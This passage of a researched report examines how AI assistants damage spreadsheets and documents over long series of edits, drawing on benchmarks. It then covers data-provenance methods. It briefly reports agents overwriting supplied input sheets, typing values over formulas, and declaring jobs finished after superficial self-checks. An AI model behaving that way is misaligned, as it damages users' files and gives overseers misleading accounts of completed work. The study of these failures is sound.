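Averaged over all the models and settings, the agents did best in Excel when they had to make a single edit, but worst in Excel on longer jobs within one document. They passed 5.8% of the longer Excel tasks, compared with 12.9% for PowerPoint, 20.3% for Word and 23.3% for PDF. These percentages are low partly because the average includes small, weak models, so the order of the formats is more informative. An agent can often change one page of a PDF without affecting the next, but the cells of a workbook depend on each other, and one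 bad reference can spoil figures on several sheets.

The researchers made small files for DocOps, so a messy workbook from a real office could be harder. The automatic verdicts seem fairly reliable, since a human reviewer agreed with 122 of the 128 they checked.

### Three ways to lose a document

Jiang and colleagues sort the failures into three types. One is long-term state tracking failure, in which the agent makes local edits but loses track of the document as a whole. In one of their examples, an agent edited several pages of a PDF and left old or misplaced material in the finished file. This type also includes sheets or slides in the wrong order, missing objects, and figures that no longer match across documents.

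A semantic verification gap occurs when the agent accepts a result because it looks plausible, without checking whether it works. For example, a spreadsheet may have sensible-looking numbers in cells that should contain formulas, or its formulas may be wrong. Reading a cell back doesn't catch either error if the agent only confirms that a number is present.

Destructive editing breaks something that was already in the file, such as a formula, a style or a rule that limits what people can enter in a cell. In the PowerPoint example, the agent changed how a table looked on the slide but didn't correctly update the table itself.

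The faulty edit to the sales files helps distinguish the categories. Leaving "42%" in the report is a tracking failure, and typing 9.37 over the SUM formula is destructive editing. If the assistant then checks only that the cell contains 9.37 before declaring the job finished, that is a verification gap.

Verification gaps were the most common type overall. The researchers classified failures mainly by which check the file failed, so the labels describe the finished file better than they explain what the agent did wrong. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by telling the assistant to check its own work, because agents already do some checking, and much of it is confirming that the file exists and the numbers look right.

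### Most cells right, most workbooks wrong

An AI assistant can score well on individual cells and still be unlikely to produce a correct workbook. The clearest numbers are in *SpreadsheetBench 2* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 321 business spreadsheet tasks. The workbooks have 11.8 sheets on average, and a typical task requires changes to several hundred cells. The leaderboard on the *SpreadsheetBench* website (Ma, Zhang and colleagues) dates the model scores to March 26, 2026.

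The researchers compared each finished workbook with a correct version made by financial experts. They calculated what share of the cells that needed changing ended up with the right value. They also counted a task as correct only if every cell in the workbook matched, including the ones the model should have left alone.

Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models, got 77.2% of the target cells right, but its overall accuracy was 34.9%. The overall accuracy includes 24 chart tasks, which another AI model graded against a checklist. Without those tasks, 97 of Claude's 297 workbooks, or 33%, were fully correct.

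| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Target cells right | Workbooks fully right |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a template | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Financial modelling | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Debugging | 50.4% | 12.0% |

In financial modelling, an average of about 10% of the target cells were wrong, but the errors clustered, much as they do in spreadsheets made by people. 34 out of 100 workbooks were perfect, so all the wrong cells were in the other 66, where on average almost one target cell in six was wrong. If the errors had been independent, almost no workbook that needed a thousand changes would have been perfect.

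One reason is that a single mistake can affect many cells. *SpreadsheetBench 2* counts every wrong value, including those that are wrong only because an earlier cell is. Its percentages therefore aren't comparable with the 3.9% cell error rate from the laboratory studies, which excludes these knock-on errors.

The clustering of errors makes a small sample of cells more informative to a reviewer than it would be if errors were scattered, because a few checks are likely to expose a badly damaged workbook. But a clean sample is weak evidence against a single wrong reference on an obscure sheet.

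When the researchers had Claude Code classify the failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, the most frequent causes were inspecting the workbook too little and changing the wrong cells. One attempt, in which Claude had to fill several groups of empty cells in a model of a bank, shows how the two are connected. Claude wrote formulas that were correct in principle, such as book value per share as total equity divided by the number of shares. But the references didn't match the layout of the rows, and only 4.1% of the target cells came out right. A reader couldn't find this error from the structure of the formula and would have to follow each reference to see what is in the cell.

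### What newer models do better

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are no longer the latest models, so these scores probably understate the performance a company could get today. This is hard to check because most tests of newer models ask them to build a workbook rather than correct a set of linked files.

Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) tested agents on financial workbooks in *MBABench*, running the products in August. The tasks come mostly from financial modelling competitions and a training course. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, closely followed by agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The top score was 92.4 out of 100 on easy tasks and 72.6 on medium-hard ones. These are weighted scores for accuracy, formulas and formatting, so 92.4 doesn't mean that 92.4% of workbooks were correct. An AI model graded the workbooks and agreed with human experts on 92% of 408 judgments.

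The individual cases in MBABench are more useful here than the scores, though several come from older versions of the products. In a trading simulation with over 1,000 rows, Claude's web version calculated the results elsewhere and pasted them into the workbook. The numbers were right, but without formulas, nobody could see how Claude had reached them. In another task, Claude had to add up four quarters of results and used a range that was off by one quarter. The total happened to match the expected answer, so checking it against a known correct value would have missed the error, which would have appeared only when the quarterly results changed.

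Yen and colleagues also found that ChatGPT Pro often overwrote the sheets of assumptions supplied with a task. In one case it replaced a sheet with its own version instead of adding to it. This is among the most damaging kinds of over-editing for tracing, because if the assistant rewrites the inputs as well as the results, the workbook can be consistent but no longer connected to the source of record.

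Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) includes scores for models released later in the year. On October 20, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 76.7%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 75.9%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 75.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 71.7%. GPT-5.5, the best model in DocOps, scored 64.5%. The newer models are clearly better at building workbooks, though the test gives partial credit and Vals AI has since replaced it with a version that uses a different AI judge.

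In the part of the test that starts from an empty workbook, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 89% of the checks on formulas but only 64% of the checks on numbers. According to Vals AI, this is because a formula passes if it refers to the right cells, even when one of those cells holds a wrong value and makes the result wrong. A figure can therefore have a correct formula and a correct-looking list of sources and still be wrong because of an error several steps earlier. This also helps explain why nearly all the models did worst on company valuations and debt-financed takeovers, which are long chains of linked calculations.

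OfficeEditBench's records label the model in the Codex runs as GPT-6 Sol, which scored 71.5% in the October test. If the label is correct, the same model met every requirement in 44 of 70 medium editing tasks and in none of the 50 hard ones. Stricter scoring explains part of that contrast, but even with partial credit Codex averaged only 51 out of 100 on the hard tasks. Doing well at building workbooks evidently doesn't carry over to editing large, linked files.

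### What each failure leaves behind

An over-edit normally shows up in a comparison of the old and new versions of a file, if someone kept the old one. That comparison won't reveal an under-edit, which can be found only by checking the passage against its source or working out the conclusion again. Some errors produce the right number for now, so the only evidence of them is in the formula.

| Failure | Example | Trace in the files |
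|---|---|---|
| Typed value instead of a formula | WorkBuddy's AVERAGE; Claude's trading simulation | The cell contains a constant and doesn't respond when its sources change |
| Dependent figure left unchanged | "42%" in the sales report | The passage is identical to the old version but disagrees with the workbook |
| New rule with old conclusions | The 15-minute delay still labelled "on time" | The rule has changed, the conclusion hasn't, and applying the rule gives a different answer |
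| Existing condition lost | The invoice requirement in the payment terms | Words from the old version are missing beside a correct new number |
| Hidden sheet made visible | Codex and the "Lists" sheet | The sheet's visibility setting differs from the old version |
| Inputs overwritten | ChatGPT Pro's new assumptions sheet | The inputs no longer match the sheet supplied with the request |
| Right formula, wrong cells | Claude's model of a bank | The references lead to rows whose labels don't fit the calculation |
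| Wrong range, right answer by chance | Claude's four-quarter total | The formula covers the wrong quarters, while the displayed number gives no sign of it |
| Table changed only on the surface | The PowerPoint table in DocOps | The slide looks updated, but the stored table has the wrong structure or content |
| Change discarded by Word | A badly repacked document | The edited XML contains the change, but Word doesn't display it |

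## How damage builds up over a long series of AI edits

Most tests of office assistants make one request and then inspect the files. A real sales report may go through dozens of requests before anyone signs it, and each edit starts from the previous version, including its mistakes. Wu and Wu leave chained edits to a future version of OfficeEditBench. The best evidence on a long series of edits therefore comes from DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that uses plain text files, which Microsoft Research published in April 2026.

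### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

To grade 20 edits in a row, researchers would normally need a correct version of the document after each one. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoided this by using only edits that have an exact inverse. One of their documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. A round trip with it works like this:

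1. The researchers give the model the ledger and ask it to split the entries into separate files by expense category.
2. In a new session, with no memory of the split, they ask the model to merge the files back into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the merged ledger with the original. If nothing has changed, the score is 100%.
4. The merged ledger, with any errors it now contains, goes into another round trip with a different task, such as converting the amounts to euros and back.

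Ten round trips make 20 edits. The program always compares the result with the original ledger, so the score reflects all the damage so far.

The benchmark has 310 sets of documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The documents are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long (a token is about three-quarters of an English word). Each set also includes 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the task doesn't need. For the ledger, these include a chart of accounts and the expense policy.

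The researchers wrote a separate comparison program for each field. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't lower it. The score measures changes in content rather than wording, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that a fifth of the words are wrong.

A round trip can hide a mistake, though. Suppose the model puts a taxi fare in the office supplies file and later merges all the files correctly. The merged ledger would match the original, but the treasurer who asked for the split would have received two files with wrong totals. In about one edit in six, models also did only part of what the instruction asked, and a partial edit is probably easier to reverse. For both reasons, the scores may slightly overstate how well the models did.

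### Results for 19 models

On average, the 19 models lost half of the score by the end. The three best lost about a quarter.

| Score compared with the original | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
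| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

IT Brew's *What does that mean for the IT pros building agents?* reported that the best models corrupted data about a quarter of the time. But 25% is the average drop in the score after 20 edits, not the chance that an edit goes wrong.

A short trial can be misleading. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip, but Kimi finished nearly 16 points ahead. A company that gets good results from an assistant on two edits still knows little about how well the assistant will do on the twentieth.

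Python files were the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models keeping at least 98% of the score, the threshold Laban and colleagues use for calling a model ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that threshold in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better with repetitive, highly structured files than with ordinary prose, so a sales table may suffer less damage than the report written around it. But earnings statements were among the weak fields, so a document full of numbers isn't necessarily safe.

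### Larger documents, unneeded files and basic tools

Larger documents were damaged more. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of 10,000. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. That is a fivefold increase, whereas adding the same loss each time would give a tenfold one, so the figures don't support Laban and colleagues' description of document size and repeated editing as compounding multiplicatively. They also had only five documents of each size, and even the largest was far smaller than OfficeEditBench's workbooks of 160,000 rows or more.

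The unneeded files did most of their harm in the later round trips. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip and by 6.3 points after ten.

In the main experiment the model writes out each edited file in full, so a slip can alter an entry unrelated to the request. When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models commands to read, write and delete files and to run Python, the final scores fell by six points on average, even though a program can change one line and leave the rest alone. GPT-5.4 dropped from 71.5% to 68.3%.

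These tools had no command for replacing a single passage. A model could do that with a Python program, but GPT-5.4 used Python alone for only 45% of its edits and wrote out the files itself for another 49%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about assistants with better editing commands.

### A few large losses

GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% after one round trip. If every round trip preserved the same proportion, the score after ten would be 0.943^10, or about 56%. The measured score after ten was 71.5%, because the losses slowed. The score fell by 5.7% in the first round trip, by 3.2% of what was left in the fifth, and by 0.8% in the tenth.

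An average doesn't show how losses are spread across round trips, so this gap isn't proof that the damage comes in occasional large losses. If each round trip had a one-in-seven chance of destroying 40% of the document and otherwise did no harm, the average loss per round trip would again be 5.7% and the average score after ten would again be 56%.

Laban and colleagues call it a critical failure when one round trip lowers the score by at least 10 points. These failures caused 81% of the damage in GPT-5.4's runs, although 45% of the runs never had one. The runs that did lost about 48 points each to critical failures, while smaller losses averaged about six points per run. Documents therefore tended to come back either nearly intact or badly damaged, and few would have been close to the average.

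Repetition probably explains part of the slowdown. Most document sets had fewer than ten tasks, so later round trips repeated earlier ones. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 finished at about 87% when it repeated one task ten times, compared with 67% when the tasks varied. The headline figure therefore probably understates the damage from a long series of varied requests.

Some documents also seem to be more fragile than others. In the first round trip, 13.9% of GPT-5.4's runs had a critical failure. If every later round trip carried the same independent risk, 78% of runs would have had one by the end, but only 55% did. The gap would appear if fragile documents broke early and sturdier ones remained, though the repeated tasks could also cause it.

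When Laban and colleagues extended the series to 100 edits, the damage never quite stopped, and GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7%. They also write that stronger models delay critical failures. That is true compared with weaker models, but GPT-5.4's first critical failure was still more likely to come in the first round trip than in any other.

### Newer models and better tools

In May 2026, the researchers responded to the attention their paper had received. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It also describes the test's tools as a simplified setup that shouldn't be taken to represent commercial products, which can add checks and specialised tools. That is a fair limit on the result, but the note contains no measurements of how much those additions help,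 and Microsoft sells products of this kind.

In VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content*, Laban suggests that developers supply narrow functions, such as one that moves an entry within a ledger, because models struggle to write reliable programs on the spot for every type of file. Laban also recommends short tasks that a person can follow rather than long unattended ones.

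No one seems to have published a rerun of DELEGATE-52 with the models released since. Those models would probably do better, since the final score rose from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4, which came out 16 months later.

Evidence on how much the tool setup matters is mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites differences of up to nearly 48 percentage points for the same model on programming tasks. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compared two setups on accounting tasks and found a clear improvement for only one model. Perhaps replacing a poor setup matters much more than switching between two decent ones. *Cassette-Editor* (2026) improved the tools for editing video. None of the three papers measures how errors build up over a long series of edits.

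In *PatchWrite*, Yang (2026) built a setup for scientific manuscripts that comes closer to what a long series of edits requires. The model can replace at most 40 consecutive lines. Software accepts the edit only if the document still compiles and every reported result appears in the experiment's log. Otherwise, it keeps the last good version.

Yang compared small, automatically checked edits with rewriting a whole section, but scripted the rewrite to change an unrelated "12 layers" to "16 layers". The rewrite's 192 failures in 192 attempts therefore don't show how often a real model would make that mistake. When a model proposed the small edits itself, the software accepted 144 of 192, and the unrelated line survived in 136 of those, so some damage still got past the automatic checks. Checking numbers against a log also misses cases where two correct results swap places, because both are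 still in the log.

### How often to save a checked version

A checked version is a saved copy that someone has compared with its sources and found correct. If a later edit goes wrong, people can return to that copy and redo only the edits made after it. Checking more often leaves fewer edits to redo, but past some point it takes more time than it saves.

Let *c* be the minutes a check takes, *r* the minutes needed to redo one edit, *q* the chance that an edit does serious damage, and *m* the number of edits between checks. If one bad edit means redoing everything since the last check, the average cost per edit is

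*c*/*m* + *r*(1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*)

GPT-5.4's 13.9% failure rate in the first round trip is equivalent to about 7% per edit. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and redoing an edit takes five. Checking and redoing then take a combined 5.7 minutes per edit if you check after every two edits, 3.4 minutes if you check after every seven, and 4.3 minutes if you check after every 20. If a check takes only one minute, the best interval is two edits.

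The formula assumes that every check finds the damage and that the second attempt works. The 7% is probably too high for correcting a single cell, because the tasks in DELEGATE-52 rearrange or convert whole documents. But the 7% counts only losses of at least 10 points, and a wrong "42%" in the sales report would be a far smaller loss.

A reasonable routine is to run quick automatic checks after every edit or two and have a person check the files every five to ten edits. The first check should come early, because many of GPT-5.4's runs failed in the first round trip. An extra check is worthwhile after any request to split, merge or reclassify a whole file, because GPT-5.2 did somewhat worse on such tasks than on local changes.

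Each check needs to compare the file with the last checked version, to isolate recent changes, and with the original, to show what has built up over the whole series. Someone who compares each version only with the one just before it will accept an old error as part of the document. Image editing has the same problem. In *ConserveEdit* (2026), drift stayed flat when the software tied every edit to the original picture, but built up when an unmasked edit used the current picture as its reference. *EditAgent* (2026) checks after every turn that earlier requests still hold, because a later edit can undo one unnoticed.

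For the ledger, a program can count the entries, add up the amounts and match each entry by date, payee and amount. A word count is quicker, and a data scientist quoted by IT Brew recommends it for documents that shouldn't change, but it mostly catches missing text. Deletions accounted for only 22% to 27% of the damage by the two Claude models in DELEGATE-52. The rest was content that was present but wrong, and an error such as changing 2.07 to 2.70 leaves the word count the same.

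Asking another model whether two versions mean the same thing isn't a good substitute either. When Laban and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.4 on versions of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the detailed scores. AI judges also tended to overrate damaged documents because the documents still looked much like the originals.

If a comparison finds serious damage, going back to the checked version is safer than asking the assistant to repair the current one. The repair is another edit that could cause more damage, and the information it needs may no longer be in the file.

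## Ways to define and compute where a number came from

Comparing a saved version with its sources requires knowing each figure's sources. Someone who asks where the 10.00 in the sales workbook came from may want to know which cell it was copied from, which inputs it depends on, or how a calculation combined those inputs. Database researchers have a definition for each of these, because a query (a request that selects and combines stored rows) returns an answer without showing which rows it came from.

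Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, distinguished where-provenance from why-provenance. Where-provenance is the location in the source data from which a query took a value. Why-provenance is the source data that explains why the value is in the answer at all. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, added how-provenance, a record of how the query combined its inputs. For the sales files before the correction, the answers are:

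| | Total in the workbook, 10.00 | West's bar in the chart, 2.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Where: copied from which cell? | None | B4 |
| Why: which inputs suffice? | B2, B3 and B4 together | B4 |
| How: combined in what way? | Added, once each | Copied unchanged |

### Where, why and how

Where-provenance covers only values that a query copies. The 10.00 total has none, because SUM computed it from the regional cells instead of copying it from one. Where-provenance is therefore good for finding outdated copies, but it cannot trace a total or a growth rate.

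Where-provenance also depends on how someone wrote the query. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) uses a travel database in which an agency's name appears in both a table of agencies and a table of tours. Two queries can return the same list but have different where-provenance because they take the name from different tables. Similarly, two slides can take last year's 8.00 from different files and agree until someone corrects only one of the files.

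The why-provenance of an answer is its set of witnesses, where each witness is a set of input rows that is enough to put that answer in the result. The sales total has one witness, consisting of all three regions, but some answers have several. In the travel database, one query lists the agencies that offer boat tours. BayTours has two witnesses. One is its agency record and a boat tour in Santa Cruz, and the other is the same agency record and a boat tour in Monterey. A plain list of those three rows would suggest that BayTours needs both tours to be on the list, when either is enough.

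The difference can save a reviewer work. The sentence "At least one region sold more than $3 million" has two witnesses, North at 4.20 and South at 3.10. A reviewer who has confirmed North's figure doesn't need to check South's, because North's figure alone makes the sentence true.

Green and colleagues represent how-provenance as an expression in which each letter stands for an input row. Multiplication means that the query used those rows together, and addition means that it had alternative ways to reach the same answer. In one of their examples, two answers both draw on rows *r* and *s*, and their expressions are 2*r*² + *rs* and 2*s*² + *rs*. If row *r* turns out to be unreliable, setting *r* to 0 reduces the first expression to 0, so nothing trustworthy supports that answer any more. The second expression becomes 2*s*², so row *s* alone still supports the other answer.

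A plain list of contributing rows would be the same for both answers. Green and colleagues call that list why-provenance and criticise it for this reason. The criticism is a little unfair to the 2001 definition, which uses witnesses. Witnesses would distinguish the two answers, but they would not show that the query used a row twice.

All of these records follow the formula as written, so they can make a figure seem to depend on numbers that don't affect it. North and South together sold 7.30, and an analyst could calculate that as =B2+B3 or as =B5-B4. West is in the lineage of =B5-B4 because the total includes it, but correcting West doesn't change the result, since 9.37 − 2.07 is still 7.30. A search through the lineage therefore finds figures that may need to change, and some of them won't.

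### Annotated sums

The 2007 expressions record which rows an answer depends on, but they can't describe a total because they don't include amounts. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) shows why labeling whole rows isn't enough. The database would have to store a separate total for every combination of rows that someone might later delete. That means seven totals for three regions and more than a million for 20.

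Their solution is to attach the labels to the values inside the sum:

*n*⊗4.20 + *s*⊗3.10 + *w*⊗2.70

The tokens *n*, *s* and *w* stand for the North, South and West rows, and the symbol ⊗ ties each token to an amount. The sum is not evaluated until someone replaces the tokens with numbers, when ⊗ becomes ordinary multiplication. Setting all three tokens to 1 gives the usual total, 10.00. Setting only *w* to 0 removes West and leaves 7.30. Setting only *w* to 2 counts West twice and gives 12.70, so if a reviewer finds 12.70 on an old slide, a likely explanation is that somebody entered West twice.

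Tokens can also stand for things other than rows, such as files. Suppose North and South came from one file, *f*, and West from another, *g*. The sum is then *f*⊗4.20 + *f*⊗3.10 + *g*⊗2.70. The rules for ⊗ let you combine terms that share a token, which gives *f*⊗7.30 + *g*⊗2.70. Anyone who distrusts file *g* can see that it accounts for 2.70 of the total.

Amsterdamer and colleagues also use tokens for access rights. In their example, a database holds two secret salaries, 20 and 30, and one public salary, 10. The annotated maximum gives 30 for a reader with clearance for secret data and 10 for a reader without it, and the database doesn't have to rerun the query. For totals by group, the method adds a label to each group as a whole, so if someone deletes the only region in a country, the country disappears from the table instead of remaining with sales of zero.

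A plain link from the report to B5 doesn't help with any of these questions, because it leads only to what B5 contains now, which after the faulty edit is a typed value. An annotated sum keeps the parts with the total, so it would still work on a slide emailed without the workbook. But it is a snapshot, so if South's sales change to 3.30, the expression will still contain 3.10 until a program rebuilds it.

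The method covers sums, products, minimums and maximums. It also covers averages, by combining a sum with a count. To compute a share, a program can set the tokens first and then divide. For example, without West, North's share would be 4.20 / 7.30, or 57.5%.

### Recording lineage or working it out later

Software can record lineage during a calculation or reconstruct it when somebody asks. *TrajectoryDB* (2026) gives examples of both. Smoke and Titian record the links as they process the data, which adds some time to every run. GProM stores nothing in advance and rewrites the query to compute provenance on demand, so only those requests take extra time. The PostgreSQL database can also compute some provenance through an add-on. The add-on's documentation on PGXN, a directory of PostgreSQL add-ons, describes one function that returns the witnesses for each row of a result and another that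 returns the how-provenance expression.

A workbook is an on-demand system, so a number can be traced only while its formulas survive. After the faulty edit, the total can be traced only from an older version or a record made at the time of the edit. When an assistant edits files unattended, it is safer to record each number's source as the edits happen.

### A graph for one slide figure

The database definitions leave out people, programs and dates. *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, adds them with three basic terms. An entity is anything whose history someone wants to describe, such as a file, a headline or the value in a cell. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened.

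After the faulty edit, part of the graph for the deck's headline would look like this:

```
entity     Headline "up 17.1%"
              | was generated by
              v
activity   Rewriting the headline -- was associated with --> agent: AI assistant
              | used                                             | acted on behalf of
              v                                                  v
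entity     Growth in B7, 17.1%                               agent: analyst
              | was generated by
              v
activity   Recalculating the workbook
              | used
              v
entities   Total in B5, 9.37; last year in B6, 8.00
```

The arrows point back in time, so a reader starts at the slide and works back. One more step back would show that the total was typed in, because the activity behind B5 is now the assistant's calculation instead of the SUM formula. The graph would also contain the old headline, "up 25%", because PROV treats each version as a separate entity and can mark one as a revision of another.

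The agents in a record show whom to ask about a number. In the running example in W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a blogger called Betty sees what looks like a mistake in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She follows the record from the article to the chart, then to the government data and the list of regions behind it, and then to Derek, who compiled the chart for an outside company.

PROV lets whoever keeps the record choose the level of detail. "The assistant edited the deck" is a valid entry, but it won't help someone who doubts a number in the deck's headline. To trace numbers, the record needs entities as small as a cell or a phrase.

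PROV also distinguishes use from derivation. If an artist mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, the painting session used the paint, but we wouldn't normally say the painting derives from it. W3C concludes that use followed by production is necessary for derivation but not sufficient, and it leaves open how to establish that one thing derives from another. In the graph above, the assistant read B7 and then wrote the headline, but the claim that the headline's 17.1% came from B7 needs separate support.

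### Spreadsheet portals

Williams and Gordon (2021), in *Where-Provenance for Bidirectional Editing in Spreadsheets*, built where-provenance into a spreadsheet prototype at Microsoft Research. They call a value with links to its origin a portal. In their first example, a column contains country names with inconsistent capitals, and a formula produces a sorted list of the distinct names. The list includes "england", and its portal links to the two cells with that spelling, B5 and B6. A panel beside the sheet shows the links and highlights both cells. If the user changes "england" to "England" in the list, the program corrects B5 and B6 and then recalculates.

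Williams and Gordon found 17 functions in Excel's list that would support portals without further changes, including SORT, FILTER and VLOOKUP, which looks up a value in a table. Another 17, including MAX, would need small changes. MAX returns a copy of the largest regional figure, North's 4.20, so it could pass on the link to B2.

Where-provenance doesn't carry through arithmetic, because the result of A1+B1 isn't a copy of either cell. In the Enron spreadsheets, 71.4% of formulas contain an operator such as a plus or division sign. Williams and Gordon reply that people may seldom want to edit the result of an addition and have it change the inputs, whereas users have been asking for years to edit the results of lookups. That is a reasonable defence of portals as an editing tool, but it doesn't help with tracing. Of the ten figures that depend on West, only the bar in the chart is a straight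 copy, so portals would cover only that one even if they extended into slides and reports.

For a reviewer, the panel that shows a number's origin is more useful than the ability to edit the source through a linked copy. That ability is risky when an assistant does the editing, because a "correction" to a summary sheet would overwrite the source data. Williams and Gordon suggest that users switch portals on only for chosen values, mainly because tracking every value could be slow and some users won't want it. Protecting the source data is another good reason to limit portals this way.

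### Documents that lead back to their data

Fluid, an open-source programming language, can trace arithmetic as well as copies. *Cognacy Queries over Dependence Graphs for Transparent Visualisations* (Bond, David and colleagues, 2024) describes how Fluid gives every part of every value an address when a program runs and builds a graph of which parts each result depends on. The reader can follow the graph in either direction by moving the mouse over a number in the data or a point on a chart.

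One of their charts shows projected methane emissions and a moving average. Pointing at the value 104.69 in the data highlights one point on the emissions curve and three on the average. Fluid then traces back from those points and marks four more data values that contributed to them, which Bond and colleagues call linked inputs. In the sales example, tracing forward from West would reach the total, the growth rate and the shares, and tracing back from those would reach North, South and last year's figure.

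In tests, 81% of queries were fast enough to seem instantaneous, compared with 25% for an earlier method that stored a full trace of the program. The highlighting shows which data a result needed, but not whether the program added the values, averaged them or took the largest. Readers have to look at the code to find that out.

*AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (Piscitelli, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) extends this from charts to sentences. In a transparent document, the author replaces a phrase with a small Fluid program that produces it from the data. The paper's example is a paragraph from a research article that compares language-processing models. Pointing at the words "does not further improve" highlights the results they are based on, and if those results change enough, the phrase becomes "further improves".

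This would have prevented the under-edit in the sales report. If a program produced the "42%", correcting West would change it to 44.8%, and pointing at West in the data would highlight the sentence about North. The verb in "Sales rose 25%" could also come from the data, and would change to "fell" if the total dropped below 8.00. But transparent documents are web pages written in Fluid, so a company that works in Word and PowerPoint can't just turn the feature on.

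### How well AI writes the links

Few authors would write a program for every phrase, so Piscitelli and colleagues built a tool in which a language model does it.

1. One AI agent marks phrases that the data could produce, such as numbers, comparisons and trends.
2. The author chooses a phrase, and a second agent writes a Fluid expression for it.
3. The software runs the expression and checks that the result matches the phrase exactly. If it doesn't, the agent gets the error message and tries again.
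4. The author points at the phrase in the new version, sees which data it highlights, and accepts or rejects the expression.

Sometimes the expression is right and the author's sentence is wrong. If the attempts end with a phrase that differs from the text, the author can adopt the new phrase.

In tests on tables and descriptions from scientific articles, the second agent, running on GPT-4o, wrote a correct expression in 74.9% of cases when it could see the phrase it had to reproduce, and in 57.1% when it couldn't. The higher figure applies to adding links to a finished report, while the lower one is closer to what to expect when an assistant writes a new sentence and nobody knows the right number yet.

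The success rate was 97% for minimums and maximums, about 77% for values looked up in the table and just over 68% for comparisons, but only 20% for differences and zero for rankings. The low rate for differences is a problem for business reports, where growth and changes against budget are among the most common figures. The success rate was 91% for phrases that combined two kinds of operation, 62% for phrases with one and zero for phrases with three. This probably reflects which phrases happened to be in each group more than any benefit from complexity.

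GPT-4o is an old model that scored far below newer ones on DELEGATE-52, so a current model would probably do better. A more lasting result is that expressions can look right but be wrong, which the researchers tested by changing the data in the tables and running the expressions again. Of 300 test runs, 121 had at least one error on the changed data, although 42 of those eventually succeeded. In one case, the agent had to retrieve the time for the LSTM model but wrote an expression that retrieved the time for LSTM2. The expression passed on the original data and failed only when the data changed.

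Checking for an exact match with the text can't catch this, because an expression containing only the typed number would match too. The tool doesn't yet run the altered-data tests while an author is working, so the author has to notice that the wrong row is highlighted.

### What a list of sources cannot show

A spreadsheet formula specifies how to compute an output from its inputs. For example, B2/B5 always gives the same share for the same inputs, and the result depends only on those two cells and their own inputs. When a language model rewrites a paragraph, no comparable rule connects the old material to the new.

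Suppose an assistant reads the corrected workbook, the ledger and last quarter's report, and then writes "North brought in 44.8%." It may have copied the number from C2, divided 4.20 by 9.37, or repeated a figure from last quarter's report that happened to be the same. The list of files it read is identical in all three cases, so it shows only what the assistant could have used. The list is also incomplete, because a model can produce facts from its training data.

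You can find out whether an input to a formula matters by removing it, but the same experiment is much harder to interpret with a model. If someone clears C2 and the assistant still writes 44.8%, C2 may still have been the source the first time, because the model can also calculate the share from B2 and B5. In why-provenance terms, C2 is one witness, and B2 and B5 together are another. If the number does change, the cause may be the missing cell or variation between model runs.

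*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes BLIP, a system that looks for checkable provenance within a single model call. The paper names three difficulties that a database query doesn't have: the request and the data can be ambiguous, nobody can see how the model reached its answer, and the search for provenance costs money in model calls. It leaves chains of calls to future work, and an office assistant that reads, edits and rereads three files makes such a chain.

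Asking the assistant for its source doesn't establish where a number came from, because the reply is also generated text. If the assistant names C2 and C2 contains 44.8%, the reviewer knows that the number agrees with the workbook, but not that it came from there. Agreement is usually enough for signing off a finished report, but the lack of a link between C2 and the sentence matters later, when C2 changes.

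### Having the model write a formula or reference

The model's hidden reasoning doesn't matter for a number's lineage if the model writes something that ordinary software can run or look up. In a workbook, the model can write a formula instead of a typed value, so that the spreadsheet program does the calculation. For figures that come from a database, it can write a query.

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) applies the idea to prose with a method called SymGen. The model writes a sentence with the names of data fields in place of the values, and a simple program fills in the values. For the sales report, the model would write "North brought in" followed by a reference to C2, and the program would insert 44.8%. A reader can point at the number to see which field it came from. This is where-provenance in the strict sense, since the program copies the value.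 However, SymGen doesn't force the model to use references, so the model can still write a fact from the data as plain text with no link.

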